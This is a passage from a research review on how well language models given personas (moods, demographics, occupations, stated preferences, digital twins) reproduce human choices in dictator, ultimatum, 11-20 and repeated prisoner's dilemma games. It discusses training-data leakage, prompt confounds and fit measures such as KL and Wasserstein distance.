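The one success is only weak evidence that simulated players predict what people do, because Gao and colleagues tested GPT-4o on the same answers they had trained it on. They point out that the result doesn't show how the model would do in another game.

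Some of the failures may have come from misreading the rules. Claude 3 Opus explained that it could earn 40 shekels by asking for 20 if the other player asked for 19, but in that case the other player would get the bonus. Newer models would probably make fewer such mistakes, but understanding the rules isn't enough to produce the mix of answers people give.

A model can also seem to improve without changing its answers. GPT-4 chose 19 in all three versions, and it was closer to people in the variants only because people had moved towards 19. In Arad and Rubinstein's figures, the share of people asking for 19 rose from 12% to 40% in the costless version, although Gao and colleagues write that people's choices did not change significantly there.

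### Personas built from a theory

Manning and Horton (2026), in *General Social Agents*, agree that demographic details are of little use in this game, because age and income are poor predictors of how far ahead someone reasons. They instead wrote ten personas about reasoning, such as "You vary between a 1, 2, and 3-level thinker", and explained what a level is. GPT-4o first reasoned about the game as each persona and then chose a number. Manning and Horton found the mixture of personas that best matched the choices of the 108 people who played the basic version. That mixture gave 47% of the weight to the persona quoted above and 34% to one that varied between levels 0 and 5.

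Without a persona, GPT-4o asked for 19 in 87% of runs, and the KL divergence of its answers from the human answers was 2.7. The mixture reduced this to 0.3. Manning and Horton then tried the same mixture on the other two versions. The divergence fell from 0.93 to 0.15 in the costless version and from 0.95 to 0.28 in the cycle version.

They also fitted three sets of personas that were not based on any theory. The best mixture of historical figures was 89% Julius Caesar, and the best mixture of Myers-Briggs personality types was entirely ENFP. Neither fitted even the basic game well, with divergences of 2.16 and 2.36. The third set contained personas that always picked a given number. It fitted the basic game perfectly, because mixing ten fixed answers can reproduce any set of shares. In both variants, all three sets did worse than GPT-4o without a persona.

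This is a good reason to test personas in a different game from the one used to fit them. It is less clear how much the theory contributed at this stage, because Manning and Horton already knew that Arad and Rubinstein had explained the results of all three versions by low levels of reasoning and some random choice.

New games provide a better test. Manning and Horton wrote four, with requests from 1 to 10 or 1 to 7, and collected the models' answers before 955 people played. The mixture's answers diverged from the new players' answers 53% to 73% less than those of GPT-4o without a persona. In two of the games, the mixture predicted the new players' answers better than Arad and Rubinstein's original human data did.

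They then defined a family of 883,320 games by varying the range of numbers, the size of the bonus and the rules for earning it. In some games both players could get the bonus, and in others only one could. They drew 1,500 games at random and analysed the choices of 4,249 people, about three per game. They did not refit the personas, which were months old by then.

The comparison measures how much probability each method gave to the number a person actually chose. On a geometric average over the games, the persona mixture gave that number 1.54 times as much probability as GPT-4o without a persona, 1.38 times as much as a Nash equilibrium, and 1.48 times as much as the cognitive hierarchy model. The cognitive hierarchy model is a standard theory in which players differ in how many steps they reason and the least sophisticated choose at random.

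The ratio against a uniform guess was only 1.22. In a game with ten options, this means the mixture gave about a 12% probability to the number a person picked, compared with 10% for a uniform guess. The same figures imply that the equilibrium, the cognitive hierarchy model and GPT-4o without a persona all did worse than the uniform guess, so beating them is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems. Still, the mixture helped predict choices in games that no one had played before, which none of the methods in Gao and colleagues' study had been shown to do. Because the games were a random sample, the result should hold across the whole family, but this doesn't extend to bargaining or sharing games outside it.

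### Copies of real individuals

Another way to get varied answers is to base each persona on a real person, creating what researchers call a digital twin. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built twins by prompting GPT-4.1 with each participant's answers to more than 500 questions about their personality, finances, reasoning and background. They then ran 19 new studies, on subjects such as privacy, politics and hiring algorithms, and compared people with their own twins on 164 outcomes.

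They define accuracy as one minus the average distance between a person's answer and the twin's, with distance expressed as a fraction of the scale's width. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. They also use the correlation across people to measure whether people who answer higher than others have twins who do the same.

| | Accuracy | Correlation |
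|---|---|---|
| **Random answers** | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| **No information about the person** | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| **14 demographic facts** | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| **Full twin, over 500 answers** | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The hundreds of extra answers barely changed accuracy but improved the correlation. Peng and colleagues explain the difference with an example of two people who rate their lack of control at 2 and 4. Demographic personas might answer 3 for both, and full twins might answer 3 and 5. Both sets of answers are off by one point per person, but only the full twins' answers show which person feels less in control.

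Peng and colleagues describe five distortions. The twins differ too little from one another, with a smaller standard deviation than people in 154 of the 164 outcomes. Their answers are stereotyped, closer to those of the demographic personas than to those of the people they copy. They are more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics. Their answers lean towards certain opinions, including trust in other people and acceptance of technology. They are also too rational, answering factual questions perfectly and avoiding common errors of judgement.

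Most of these studies were surveys of attitudes and intentions, so the numbers may not carry over to games with stated payoffs. But Gao and colleagues also found a lack of variety with their 143 demographic personas. Excessive rationality would also matter in games, where people often don't choose the equilibrium.

### Models that give probabilities

Language models produce one answer at a time, but a newer type of system, the decision model, takes a question and a fixed list of options and gives a probability for every option at once. *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation* (Saxena, Caccioli and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) compared ten decision models with eight language models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The models played without personas in the dictator, ultimatum, trust and public goods games and in a game of risk in which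 players open boxes, one of which contains a bomb. The ultimatum and trust games each have two roles, so there were seven decisions to compare with human data published by other researchers in 2024. Saxena and colleagues sorted all answers into ten equal ranges.

They compared the spread of answers using the Wasserstein distance, which is how far the answers would have to move, on average, to turn one distribution into the other. If half of people give 0 and half give 50 out of 100, a model that always gives 25 is 25% of the range away from them. The four decision models that score highest on general benchmarks were closer to people than the language models in 79 of 80 comparisons, and the other showed no clear difference.

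The language models were better at finding the typical answer. Saxena and colleagues tested this by drawing one answer from a model and one from a person, and counting a win for the model if its answer was more common among people. A model that always gives the most common human answer never loses, so it can score higher than people score against each other. Several language models scored higher than people, and all of them beat the four leading decision models.

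The decision models' success in matching the spread of human answers is less impressive when compared with a uniform guess. Saxena and colleagues tested each of the four decision models with two answer formats. Five of the eight combinations were closer to people's answers than the uniform guess was, by 0.9 to 2.4 percentage points of the range, and three were further away. The language models were all about 8 to 18 points further away than the uniform guess. Saxena and colleagues note that the uniform guess is hard to beat in some games because the human answers were themselves close to uniform. The leading decision models found the typical answer more often than the uniform guess, so they carry some information about people. But much of their advantage over language models comes from spreading their answers out.

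The study also updates Gao and colleagues' result by showing that, after two and a half years of progress, language models without personas still did not reproduce the spread of human choices in simple games.

### Experiments the model has already read

A model that matches an old experiment may have been trained on its results. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) describes the same problem in finance. If a model's training data covered both a company's loan announcement and the jump in its share price that followed, the model can repeat what happened when asked to forecast the price from the announcement. Suproteem Sarkar and Keyon Vafa examined this bias in *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models* (2024).

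A model's score on a dataset measures its ability to predict only if the dataset did not overlap with the model's training data. Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024) call this condition "no training leakage" in *Large Language Models*, and they found signs that models had trained on common economic datasets. Companies rarely publish their training data, so the safest way to meet the condition is to test a model with public, fixed weights on material that appeared after its release. *DatedGPT* (2026) instead addresses the problem through training that takes account of dates.

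Gao and colleagues tested for leakage by asking models to state the rules of two games. In the beauty contest game, each player tries to guess two thirds of the average guess. Like the 11-20 game, it measures steps of reasoning, but it is much better known. The models stated the beauty contest's rules correctly in 75% to 100% of attempts, while the best model stated the 11-20 game's rules correctly in only 2.9%. Earlier studies had found that language models reason at least as deeply as people in the beauty contest, and familiarity with the game may explain some of that performance. The check can miss leakage, because a model may have learned from an article it can't recite.

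Peng and colleagues found a similar contrast. People often stick with whichever option is preselected. The digital twins showed this effect strongly in a well-known experiment but not in a new one.

One reply is that a model that has read about an experiment won't necessarily reproduce its results, as Horton and colleagues' dictator games showed. Saxena and colleagues make this point about their own data. They also cite a 2026 study by Ashokkumar and colleagues, in which language models accurately predicted treatment effects from experiments published after the models' training ended. That is good evidence that models can do more than recall published results. But predicting how much a treatment changes the average answer is a different task from reproducing the spread of answers, which is the task models do worst.

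Manning and Horton address memorization more directly. Very few of their 883,320 games can have appeared in any model's training data, and drawing the test games at random prevents a researcher from picking those that did.

Ludwig and colleagues also suggest using a small sample of real people to correct the simulation. Suppose the digital twins of 1,000 people give an average of 45 dollars in a dictator game. Fifty of those people then play for real and give an average of 30 dollars, while their twins gave 46. The simulation overestimated their giving by 16 dollars, so the corrected estimate for the whole group is 45 − 16 = 29 dollars. This works even if the model was trained on every published experiment, because the correction comes from new human data.

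The simulation helps more when its answers vary along with people's. If every twin gives the same amount, the correction returns the average of the fifty real people. At the average correlation of 0.2 in Peng and colleagues' studies, even the best correction of this kind would reduce the sampling variance by only about 4%, roughly the benefit of recruiting two more people. Ludwig and colleagues therefore describe simulated subjects as able to amplify a human sample but not fully replace it.

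### When one change in a prompt becomes several

An experimenter who changes one detail wants everything else to stay the same. In a laboratory it does, because the subject and the room exist before the experiment starts. A simulated subject is described only by the prompt, so when one stated detail changes, the model may also fill in the missing details differently.

Suppose a shopper will buy a soda only if it costs at most a dollar more than a rival brand, which costs 5 dollars. The shopper buys at 5 dollars and refuses at 8. A researcher gives a model the same two prices without mentioning the rival. In the text the model learned from, expensive sodas tend to appear in expensive shops, so when the researcher raises only the soda's price to 8 dollars, the model may act as though the rival's price had also risen, to 7.50. The simulated shopper then buys at both prices, and the researcher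 wrongly concludes that price doesn't matter.

Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, varied the prices of 40 grocery products from zero to twice their usual level. When they asked GPT-4o mini to fill in other details, raising a product's price led the model to give higher prices for the shopper's last purchase and the competing product, and a later expiry date. They also asked 991 Americans whether they would buy the products. Fewer said they would as prices rose, but the model's purchases first rose and then fell.

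The obvious remedy is to state the missing details, as Horton and colleagues did when they added the typical wage to their hiring experiment. Adding demographic details brought Gui and Toubia's results closer to people's, but when they stated the competitor's price, simulated shoppers bought Coca-Cola only if it cost no more than its competitor, as if only price mattered. In another test, Gui and Toubia expanded the description of each shopper from 14 characteristics to 30, and the error fell at first and then rose again.

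Gui and Toubia recommend telling the model about the experiment instead. In their revised prompt, they explain that the price is drawn at random from a given range and that the customer doesn't know this. This reduced the error for every model they tested, by between 1% and more than 60%. For GPT-4o mini, the average gap between predicted and actual purchase rates fell from 53 to 40 percentage points. This is still poor, since always predicting 50% can never be off by more than 50 points. Training the model on human answers for other products helped much more, and reduced the gap to 11 points when combined with the revised prompt.

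The revised prompt also changed the model's role from a customer to an expert in predicting customers. Some of the improvement may have come from the new role, and the comparison can't separate its effect from that of the other revisions.

Persona experiments in economic games have the same problem. If a "selfish" proposer in the ultimatum game offers 20 dollars where a neutral one offers 50, the word may have reduced the weight the model gives to the other player's payoff. It may also have changed the model's prediction of how low an offer the responder would accept. Stating the responder's minimum in the prompt would remove that ambiguity, but the model might then offer exactly the minimum, much as the simulated shoppers fixed on the competitor's price.

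## Does an assigned identity change what a model gives, offers and accepts?

Personas often change what a model does in a one-shot game, but some of these changes are more informative than others. "You are selfish" is almost an instruction to keep the money in a dictator game, while "you are a 45-year-old electrician" leaves the model to infer how much such a person would give. The experiments use four kinds of persona: stated preferences, personality traits or moods, demographic backgrounds, and occupations or social roles. Most studies check whether choices change, some check whether they change in the same direction as people's, and fewer check whether the size of the change also matches.

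### What models do without an identity

In dictator games, people give about 28% on average, but few give exactly that. In Engel's review, 36% of dictators gave nothing, 17% gave half and 5% gave everything. Ma (2024) uses this review for comparison in *Can Machines Think Like Humans?*

Einwiller and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-4.1 mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash. When the models did not split the money evenly, they mostly gave more than half, and Grok, Gemini and Llama often gave away most of it. Qwen instead kept more for itself. DeepSeek and Claude stayed close to half whatever the amount or the currency. Unlike people, Gemini gave a larger share, not a smaller one, when there was more money to divide.

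Wang and colleagues also had their models play the ultimatum game. GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Qwen gave more than people do as dictators, but only Qwen offered significantly more as a proposer. As responders, all the models except DeepSeek would accept less than people would, and GPT-4o set its minimum at one dollar out of 100 in all 100 runs. *Bias-Adjusted LLM Agents for Human-Like Decision-Making via Behavioral Economics* (Kitadai, Fukasawa and Nishino, 2025) reports a similar result for GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Without personas, all three accepted nearly any offer above 20 out of 100, whereas people become gradually more willing to accept as the offer rises.

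GPT-4o gives 50 dollars as dictator but also accepts 1 dollar when the other player keeps 99, which is an odd combination. A player who gives 50 dollars out of dislike for inequality should reject that split, and a player who only wants money should give nothing as dictator. Both answers would fit a preference for making the total as large as possible and dividing it equally when the total is fixed. They would also fit a trained habit of being agreeable.

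If a model without a persona is more generous and forgiving than people, any persona that makes it a little stingier or harder to please will bring it closer to human data, even if the shift has nothing to do with the persona's content.

### When the persona states the preference

Models respond strongly to personas that name a preference. In Horton and colleagues' dictator games, models told what to care about nearly always chose accordingly. Zhang and colleagues study giving in Llama by varying one word, "generous" or "selfish".

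A large effect of "you are selfish" in the dictator game shows that the model applied the persona to the question. It doesn't show that the model can predict how selfish people behave, because the persona nearly states the answer. Someone who knew nothing about how people play the game could infer a gift of zero from the word "selfish", but many people who would admit to being selfish still give something. An identity that names no preference is a stronger test because the model has to infer how the identity relates to the amount given, and researchers can compare that relationship with human data.

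The word "selfish" implies a less obvious choice for an ultimatum responder, because people also use it for someone who insists on a large share. If a selfish persona raised GPT-4o's minimum acceptable offer from $1 to $40, the model would be following that everyday meaning even though rejecting lower offers reduces its stated payoff. That would be much clearer evidence of role-following than a selfish dictator who keeps everything.

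Kitadai and colleagues used more detailed stated preferences. They took data from a survey that paid 1,000 Americans to make choices revealing 21 traits, such as altruism, trust, risk aversion and dislike of having less than others. Each of 1,000 simulated players received one person's scores, along with their age, gender, country and result on a reasoning test. A shorter version used only six of the traits.

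The personas improved the match with human choices much more for responders than for proposers. The better of the two versions reduced the Wasserstein distance from human choices by 58% to 69% for responders, depending on the model, and by 14% to 33% for proposers. Kitadai and colleagues explain that a responder only has to judge an offer, while a proposer has to predict someone else's reaction. The traits also bear more directly on the responder's choice. Knowing that someone is "willing to punish unfair behaviour" makes it much easier to predict whether they would reject 10 dollars than what they would offer a stranger.

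Giving Gemini a thousand different personas changed its usual offer as a proposer but produced little variety. Without a persona, it offered 40 almost every time, and with the personas, its offers clustered tightly around 50.

Some of the responders' improvement may have come simply from varying the prompt. Kitadai and colleagues set the temperature to zero, so without a persona the model's response to a given offer would barely vary between runs. Giving each player irrelevant personal details would have shown how much the traits themselves contributed. The survey and the ultimatum data also came from different people, so nobody can check whether each simulated player behaved like the person it was based on.

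### Moods and personality types

A mood is a better test than "selfish" because it doesn't tell the model how much to give or accept. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) induced emotions in models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families, either by describing the emotion in the prompt or by adding a steering vector, a direction in the model's internal activations, while the model wrote its answer. Models playing the dictator had between 5 and 15 dollars to divide. Models playing the responder accepted or rejected each of the 47 whole-dollar offers below half of those amounts.

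Psychologists have found that sadness makes people give more in the dictator game, and that sadness and disgust make them reject unfair offers more often. Most of the models' choices shifted in the same directions. The effect in the dictator game was consistent among models that reason before answering and weaker among those that don't.

A bigger problem is that the effects are too large, at least when the emotion comes from a prompt. This is clearest in the paper's gambling tasks, where even a prompt describing mild fear made a Qwen model almost never gamble, however good the odds. Steering vectors produced smaller shifts that still depended on the odds, but they worked less reliably.

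Tak and colleagues noticed that a model prompted with an emotion reasons calmly about what the emotion requires. In their example, the model works out that the gamble is worth more, then declines it "since the user wants me to show fear". The model is following its role unusually openly. This helps explain the exaggeration, because a model that is trying to show fear has no reason to show only a little.

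The models' ultimatum game results may have shifted in the same direction as people's partly because of their training data. Tak and colleagues suggest that these results are so consistent because the game is well known and its emotional effects are well documented. The models were less accurate at judging how much public assistance people in financial trouble should get. Angry people recommend less, but an angry prompt or vector often made the models recommend more.

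Ma tested personality with the Myers-Briggs types, which sort people into 16 categories by four either-or traits such as thinking or feeling. Each trial combined a random type with a random demographic profile, a relationship to the recipient and an amount between 10 and 100 dollars. Ma ran 10,000 trials on each of ten models and added DeepSeek-R1 70B as a check. Ma used a regression for each model to estimate how each detail affected the share given, and compared the direction of each effect with findings from human studies.

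The table counts those comparisons by kind. Each row covers four details in eleven models, or 44 results. The table leaves out household income because studies of people have found conflicting effects.

| | Same direction as people | Opposite direction | No clear effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Age, education, gender, marriage** | 14 | 4 | 26 |
| **Myers-Briggs traits** | 24 | 2 | 18 |
| **Friendship, meeting later, option to take, amount** | 30 | 3 | 11 |

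Changes in the situation shifted the models' choices in the same direction as people's more often than changes in the assigned identity did. In the extreme case, GPT-4o gave more to a stranger it would meet afterwards and less when it could also take money, but none of the eight identity details had a clear effect on it. The largest Llama model matched people on seven of the eight details. Ma found no general tendency for larger models to behave more like people.

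These comparisons don't show how large the differences are. With thousands of answers from most models, a regression can detect a difference too small to matter. But two of the smallest models miscalculated the payoffs so often that Ma could use fewer than 800 of their trials, so some real effects may have gone undetected.

### Age, gender and other background facts

Early work on demographic identities was more encouraging than Ma's. In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2022) wrote each experiment as a record about a named person and had GPT models complete it. They varied the surname and the title, such as Mr or Ms, to suggest different genders and ethnic backgrounds, and calculated the probability that each person would accept an ultimatum offer. Larger models came closer to human results. The largest reproduced the main human pattern and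 showed a slight difference by gender, which they called a "chivalry effect".

Later results don't consistently show the improvement with size. Ma found no such trend, and GPT-4o, a much newer model, accepts a single dollar. Memorization may also have affected the earlier result. Aher and colleagues wrote new versions of their other three experiments in case the models had read the originals, but they didn't change the ultimatum game. They had also noticed that newer models could be less lifelike when estimating obscure quantities, such as the melting point of aluminium. Most of the simulated people gave the exact answer, possibly because developers had trained the models to be truthful.

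Wang and colleagues found that demographic personas have some effect. They gave models a gender, age, education level or ethnicity and compared the answers with those given without a persona. Across the study's five decisions, including a public goods game and a game of risk, 26% of the comparisons showed a statistically significant difference.

This is consistent with Ma's finding that background facts often made no difference, because the two studies make different comparisons. Suppose a model gives 50 dollars without a persona and 40 as either a man or a woman. Wang and colleagues, who compare each persona with the no-persona baseline, would count two effects, while Ma, who compares men with women, would count none. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which male and female personas shifted a model's answers in the same direction. In such a case, the model is responding mainly to being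 given a human identity, and which identity it is matters little. To find out whether a model distinguishes between kinds of people, researchers therefore have to compare personas with one another as well as with the baseline.

### Occupations and social roles

Occupations changed choices more often than demographic facts did. In Wang and colleagues' tests, 48% of the comparisons for occupations were significant. The jobs themselves may not explain the difference, because the occupational prompts included lists of tasks, which made them longer and more detailed. A list of tasks can also hint at a preference. For example, telling a model that its job is to comfort patients suggests fairly strongly that it should be kind to a stranger.

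The personas had the most influence on ultimatum responders, where 52% of comparisons were significant. This is consistent with the baseline responses. A model that already accepts one dollar can hardly lower the minimum offer it accepts, so almost any persona that changes that minimum will raise it.

However, a statistically significant difference can be tiny when a model's choices hardly vary. If a persona led GPT-4o to give 45 dollars instead of its usual 50 in ten of 100 runs, the average would fall by half a dollar, but the change would be significant in a standard test, with a *p*-value of about 0.001. The percentages therefore show how often personas have a detectable effect, but not whether the effect is as large as the differences between real people in those jobs.

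In *Playing games with GPT* (2023), Philip Brookins and Jason DeBacker told GPT-3.5 that it was an undergraduate so that they could compare it with undergraduates who had played the same games. The model tended towards fair splits. It is doubtful that the role caused this, because most models in later experiments split the money evenly without an assigned identity.

The simplest social role is "human". In *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026) told ten models to respond as if they were human, then gave them instructions from a 2011 experiment in northeast India, which explain that the lowest possible offer should earn the proposer the most. The people who read this advice still offered 19% on average, so responding as a human conflicts with maximizing the stated payoff.

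The models went in both directions:

| Model | Average ultimatum offer |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37% |
| GPT-4o | 34% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 28% |
| GPT-4 | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 20% |
| People | 19% |
| Kimi K1.5 | 6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2% |

Even Opus 4.1, which came closest to the human average, responded erratically when the amount at stake changed, while people's offers fell as a share of the total. DeepSeek-R1 gave almost nothing as dictator, and its most common ultimatum offer was one rupee. In one of its reasoning transcripts, it recalled that proposers in experiments tend to offer 30% to 40%, so ignorance of how people play doesn't fully explain its low offers.

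Polachek and colleagues also repeated the instruction to respond as a human at the end of the prompt, which raised the offers of seven models. They interpreted this as sensitivity to wording, since many of the models were already offering more than people do. For Kimi, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, though, the higher offers moved towards the human figure. Even so, repeating the instruction shouldn't change a model's offer if the model has a stable estimate of what a human would offer.

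Five of the ten models gave more as dictators than they offered as ultimatum proposers, even though only a proposer risks rejection. Polachek and colleagues see this as a failure of strategic reasoning. That may be right, but the ultimatum instructions include a longer argument for a minimal offer than the dictator instructions do, and some models may have been following that argument.

### Give, take or steal

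Experimenters can also leave the player's identity alone and rename the act. In *extreme* dictator games, players can only keep everything or give everything, so versions of the game can differ by a single verb. *The power of moral words* (2019) describes six versions with the same payoffs, in which players chose whether or not to "steal", "take", "demand", "give", "donate" or "boost". Only 5% of people acted altruistically in the "boost" version, compared with 29% in the "steal" version.

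In *Assessing Large Language Models' ability to predict how humans balance self-interest*, Capraro, Di Paolo and Pizziol (2024) gave GPT-4 these instructions and asked how 1,000 people would choose. It correctly predicted that "steal" would produce the most altruism, but it did not predict the unusually low figure for "boost". Its estimates were also far too high, at 37% for "boost" and 55% for "steal".

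These are GPT-4's predictions about people, and they don't show what GPT-4 itself would do if it could steal. A model's predictions and its own choices can differ a great deal. In 94 ordinary dictator games, GPT-4 predicted that people would give 42% on average, but they gave 31%. It expected some to give nothing, some half and some everything. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the related model GPT-4o always gave half. Asking a model about a population seems to produce more varied answers than asking about its own choice.

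Ma asked the same models both to play a person with a given profile and to predict what that person would do. GPT-4o matched the direction of human effects on four profile details when predicting and two when playing the person, a small improvement that still left it far from a good guide to human giving. The largest Llama model matched ten either way.

Calling an act "taking" is also different from allowing a player to take. In Ma's "take" condition, both players might start with 100 dollars and the dictator receive another 100. A dictator who takes 20 ends with 220 and leaves the other player with 80, an outcome that isn't available in the ordinary game. Most of Ma's models gave less when they had this option, as people do. Because they were responding to a new choice, this result doesn't show how they respond to the word "taking". Changing only the description can have the opposite effect.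 *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* (2022) reviews experiments in which people were more altruistic when the money started with the recipient and the dictator could take it, although other researchers dispute the finding. It also reports that the wording of the option to reject changes how often people reject ultimatum offers.

The closest evidence on models' own choices comes from other games and a different change of wording. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) gave models a pre-filled answer in two social dilemmas, where individual and group interests conflict. The wording of the line that presented this default mattered more than which model was playing, and a trivial rephrasing could make a model that had mostly ignored the default follow it closely. A model's own choices could well be just as sensitive to the word "steal", although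 it suggests only the kind of act, not a particular answer as a default does.

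## Do assigned identities hold up in repeated and group games?

A persona only has to influence one answer in a one-shot game. In a repeated game, each new prompt also includes the other player's past moves, which may come to influence the model more than an opening instruction to be kind or ruthless. Players can also retaliate, win back a partner's trust, or cooperate early to build a reputation, so a change in behaviour is harder to interpret. If a "cooperative" model starts defecting in round four, it may have stopped following its role, or it may be acting as a cooperative person would after being cheated.

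When players know which round is last, the argument for defecting in every round, called backward induction, only works if each player expects the other to reason the same way. Suppose mutual cooperation pays 5 dollars each, mutual defection pays 3, and a lone defector gets 7 while the cooperator gets nothing. Over six rounds against a partner who starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move, constant defection earns 22 dollars, constant cooperation earns 30, and cooperating until a final defection earns 32. A selfish player who expects this kind of partner should therefore look friendly for most of the game.

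### Telling strategies apart

The partner in that example plays tit for tat, the strategy that won a tournament run by the political scientist Robert Axelrod in 1980. Grim trigger, a harsher strategy, cooperates until the partner defects once, then defects for the rest of the game. The table shows how four strategies respond to a partner who defects only in round 3 (C means cooperate, D means defect).

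| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Partner** | C | C | D | C | C | C |
| **Unconditional cooperator** | C | C | C | C | C | C |
| **Tit for tat** | C | C | C | D | C | C |
| **Grim trigger** | C | C | C | D | D | D |
| **Unconditional defector** | D | D | D | D | D | D |

Without the defection in round 3, the first three strategies would make the same moves in every round. Even a long run of mutual cooperation can't show whether a model would cooperate unconditionally or only while its partner did.

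One defection by the partner isn't always enough to tell strategies apart either. Win-stay, lose-shift repeats an action that earned one of the two higher payoffs and otherwise switches, so after a single defection it would look exactly like grim trigger. If the partner keeps defecting, win-stay, lose-shift returns to cooperation every other round, while grim trigger never does.

### How models play without a role

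Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, tested GPT-4 and four other models of its time without assigning them personas. They told the models that the game would last ten rounds. In each round, both players earned 8 points if they both cooperated and 5 if they both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 10 and the cooperator earned nothing.

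When a partner defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine, GPT-4 cooperated once and then defected nine times. It did the same against a partner that always defected, which fits grim trigger and rules out win-stay, lose-shift. Changing the option labels, the currency and the cover story made little difference.

Akata and colleagues describe this play as unforgiving and selfish, but "selfish" fits less well. GPT-4 cooperated in all ten rounds with a partner who always cooperated, earning 80 points. It would have earned 100 by always defecting and 82 by defecting only in the last round. In further tests, GPT-4 still didn't change its play in the last round.

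Information about the partner changed GPT-4's behaviour much more. When the researchers told it that the partner would defect once and otherwise cooperate, it defected in every round, which earned the most points. When they mentioned that players sometimes make mistakes, it went back to cooperating after a defection.

GPT-4 also missed points in a game where the two players prefer different options but get nothing unless they choose the same one. A match on GPT-4's favourite gave it 10 points, and a match on the other option gave it 7. Its partner alternated between the two. GPT-4 always chose its favourite and scored 50 points over ten rounds, but taking turns would have scored 85. It could correctly predict its partner's moves from round 5, but it only began taking turns when the researchers asked it for a prediction before each choice. In a follow-up with 195 people, the same technique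 slightly increased joint cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

In *Nicer Than Humans*, Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024) ran longer games of 100 rounds with Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5. The opponents cooperated at random with a fixed probability, so the model could not influence them. The goal in the prompt was to earn as many points as possible in the long run, and defecting against such opponents earns more than cooperating in every round.

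Llama 3 cooperated in fewer than 30% of rounds with every opponent who sometimes defected, but in nearly all rounds with one who never did. It therefore came close to maximizing its own payoff, except against the opponent it could have exploited most. Llama 2 almost never cooperated with opponents who cooperated up to 40% of the time, but cooperated much more with those who cooperated in more than 60% to 70% of rounds. GPT-3.5's cooperation rate changed more gradually with its opponent's.

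Fontana and colleagues conclude that Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 are more cooperative than people. But the models played against random opponents, while the human benchmark comes from earlier experiments in which people played one another, which may explain part of the difference.

They also found that the amount of game history in the prompt can change the result. Against a constant defector, Llama 2 switched to defection within about ten rounds. With the full history in the prompt, it then gradually returned to cooperation and cooperated fully after round 50. With only the last ten rounds, it kept defecting. The return to cooperation looks more like trouble reading a long prompt than forgiveness. The amount of history did not affect Llama 3 or GPT-3.5.

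The models may also be slow to adapt to a new partner. In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025), language models matched or beat the best of 240 classical strategies, but they adjusted more slowly than people when one strategy replaced another mid-game.

### Four kinds of role and four partners

In *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation* (2023; journal version 2025), Phelps and Russell gave GPT-3.5 cooperative, competitive, altruistic and selfish roles, each worded three ways. The selfish roles were a cunning strategist, a shrewd businessperson and a calculating politician. A control group received an empty role or a neutral line such as "You are a helpful assistant."

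They combined each wording with 30 random variations in details such as capitalization, the partner's pronoun and the order of the options, which produced 450 simulated participants. Each played six-round prisoner's dilemmas with the dollar payoffs from the example above. The partner always defected, always cooperated, or played tit for tat, starting with either cooperation or defection. The participants also played a dictator game.

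| Role | Rounds with cooperation, prisoner's dilemma | Average gift, share of maximum, dictator game |
|---|---|---|
| **Altruistic** | 67% | 44% |
| **Cooperative** | 62% | 38% |
| **Control** | 56% | 18% |
| **Selfish** | 41% | 5% |
| **Competitive** | 34% | 3% |

The roles rank in the same order in both games, but the selfish and competitive roles have a weaker effect in the repeated one. The models may still be following their roles, since a selfish player can earn more by cooperating with a partner who reciprocates.

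The partner's behaviour also mattered. For two versions of GPT-3.5, the next table shows how many times higher the odds of cooperation were against a tit-for-tat partner that opened with cooperation than against one that always defected. The odds are the chance of cooperating divided by the chance of defecting.

| Role | June 2023 version | November 2023 version |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperative** | 6.8 | 3.6 |
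| **Altruistic** | 6.2 | 2.0 |
| **Control** | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| **Selfish** | 2.8 | 1.5 |
| **Competitive** | 2.2 | 1.3 |

A value of 1 would mean that the model ignored the difference between these two partners. Every role came closer to 1 in the later version, and altruistic players cooperated at least 75% of the time with every partner. The cooperative role remained the most responsive to its partner, which fits the researchers' expectation that a cooperative person would reciprocate and an altruist would keep giving.

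In most cases, the partner's first move seems to have mattered more than its strategy. The models treated a constant defector and a tit-for-tat player that opened with defection almost alike, even though the second would have rewarded cooperation. The June version with selfish and competitive roles was a partial exception, because it cooperated less with the unconditional cooperator than with tit for tat, taking some advantage of a partner that never retaliated.

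The design has some weaknesses as a test of whether a role lasts. The prompt told the model both to earn as much money as possible and to act consistently with its role. Phelps and Russell also report only one total for each six-round game, so a reader can't tell whether a role's effect faded between the first round and the last. About a tenth of the games produced no valid result, including roughly 15% in the control group and 4% in the cooperative group. If the model was more likely to refuse when it would otherwise have defected, the comparison between these groups is biased.

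### A partner who usually cooperates

Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026), in *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal*, used fuller characters. Their 20 personas had names, ages and short histories, such as a trusting psychology student and a car salesman who puts his own profit first. In this game, splitting is cooperation and stealing is defection. Players earn 3 points each if both split, and a player who steals from someone who splits earns 5. Four small open models from the Phi, Ministral and Gemma families played each persona at two temperatures against GPT-4.1 mini, which had no persona. This gave 160 sessions of 15 rounds.

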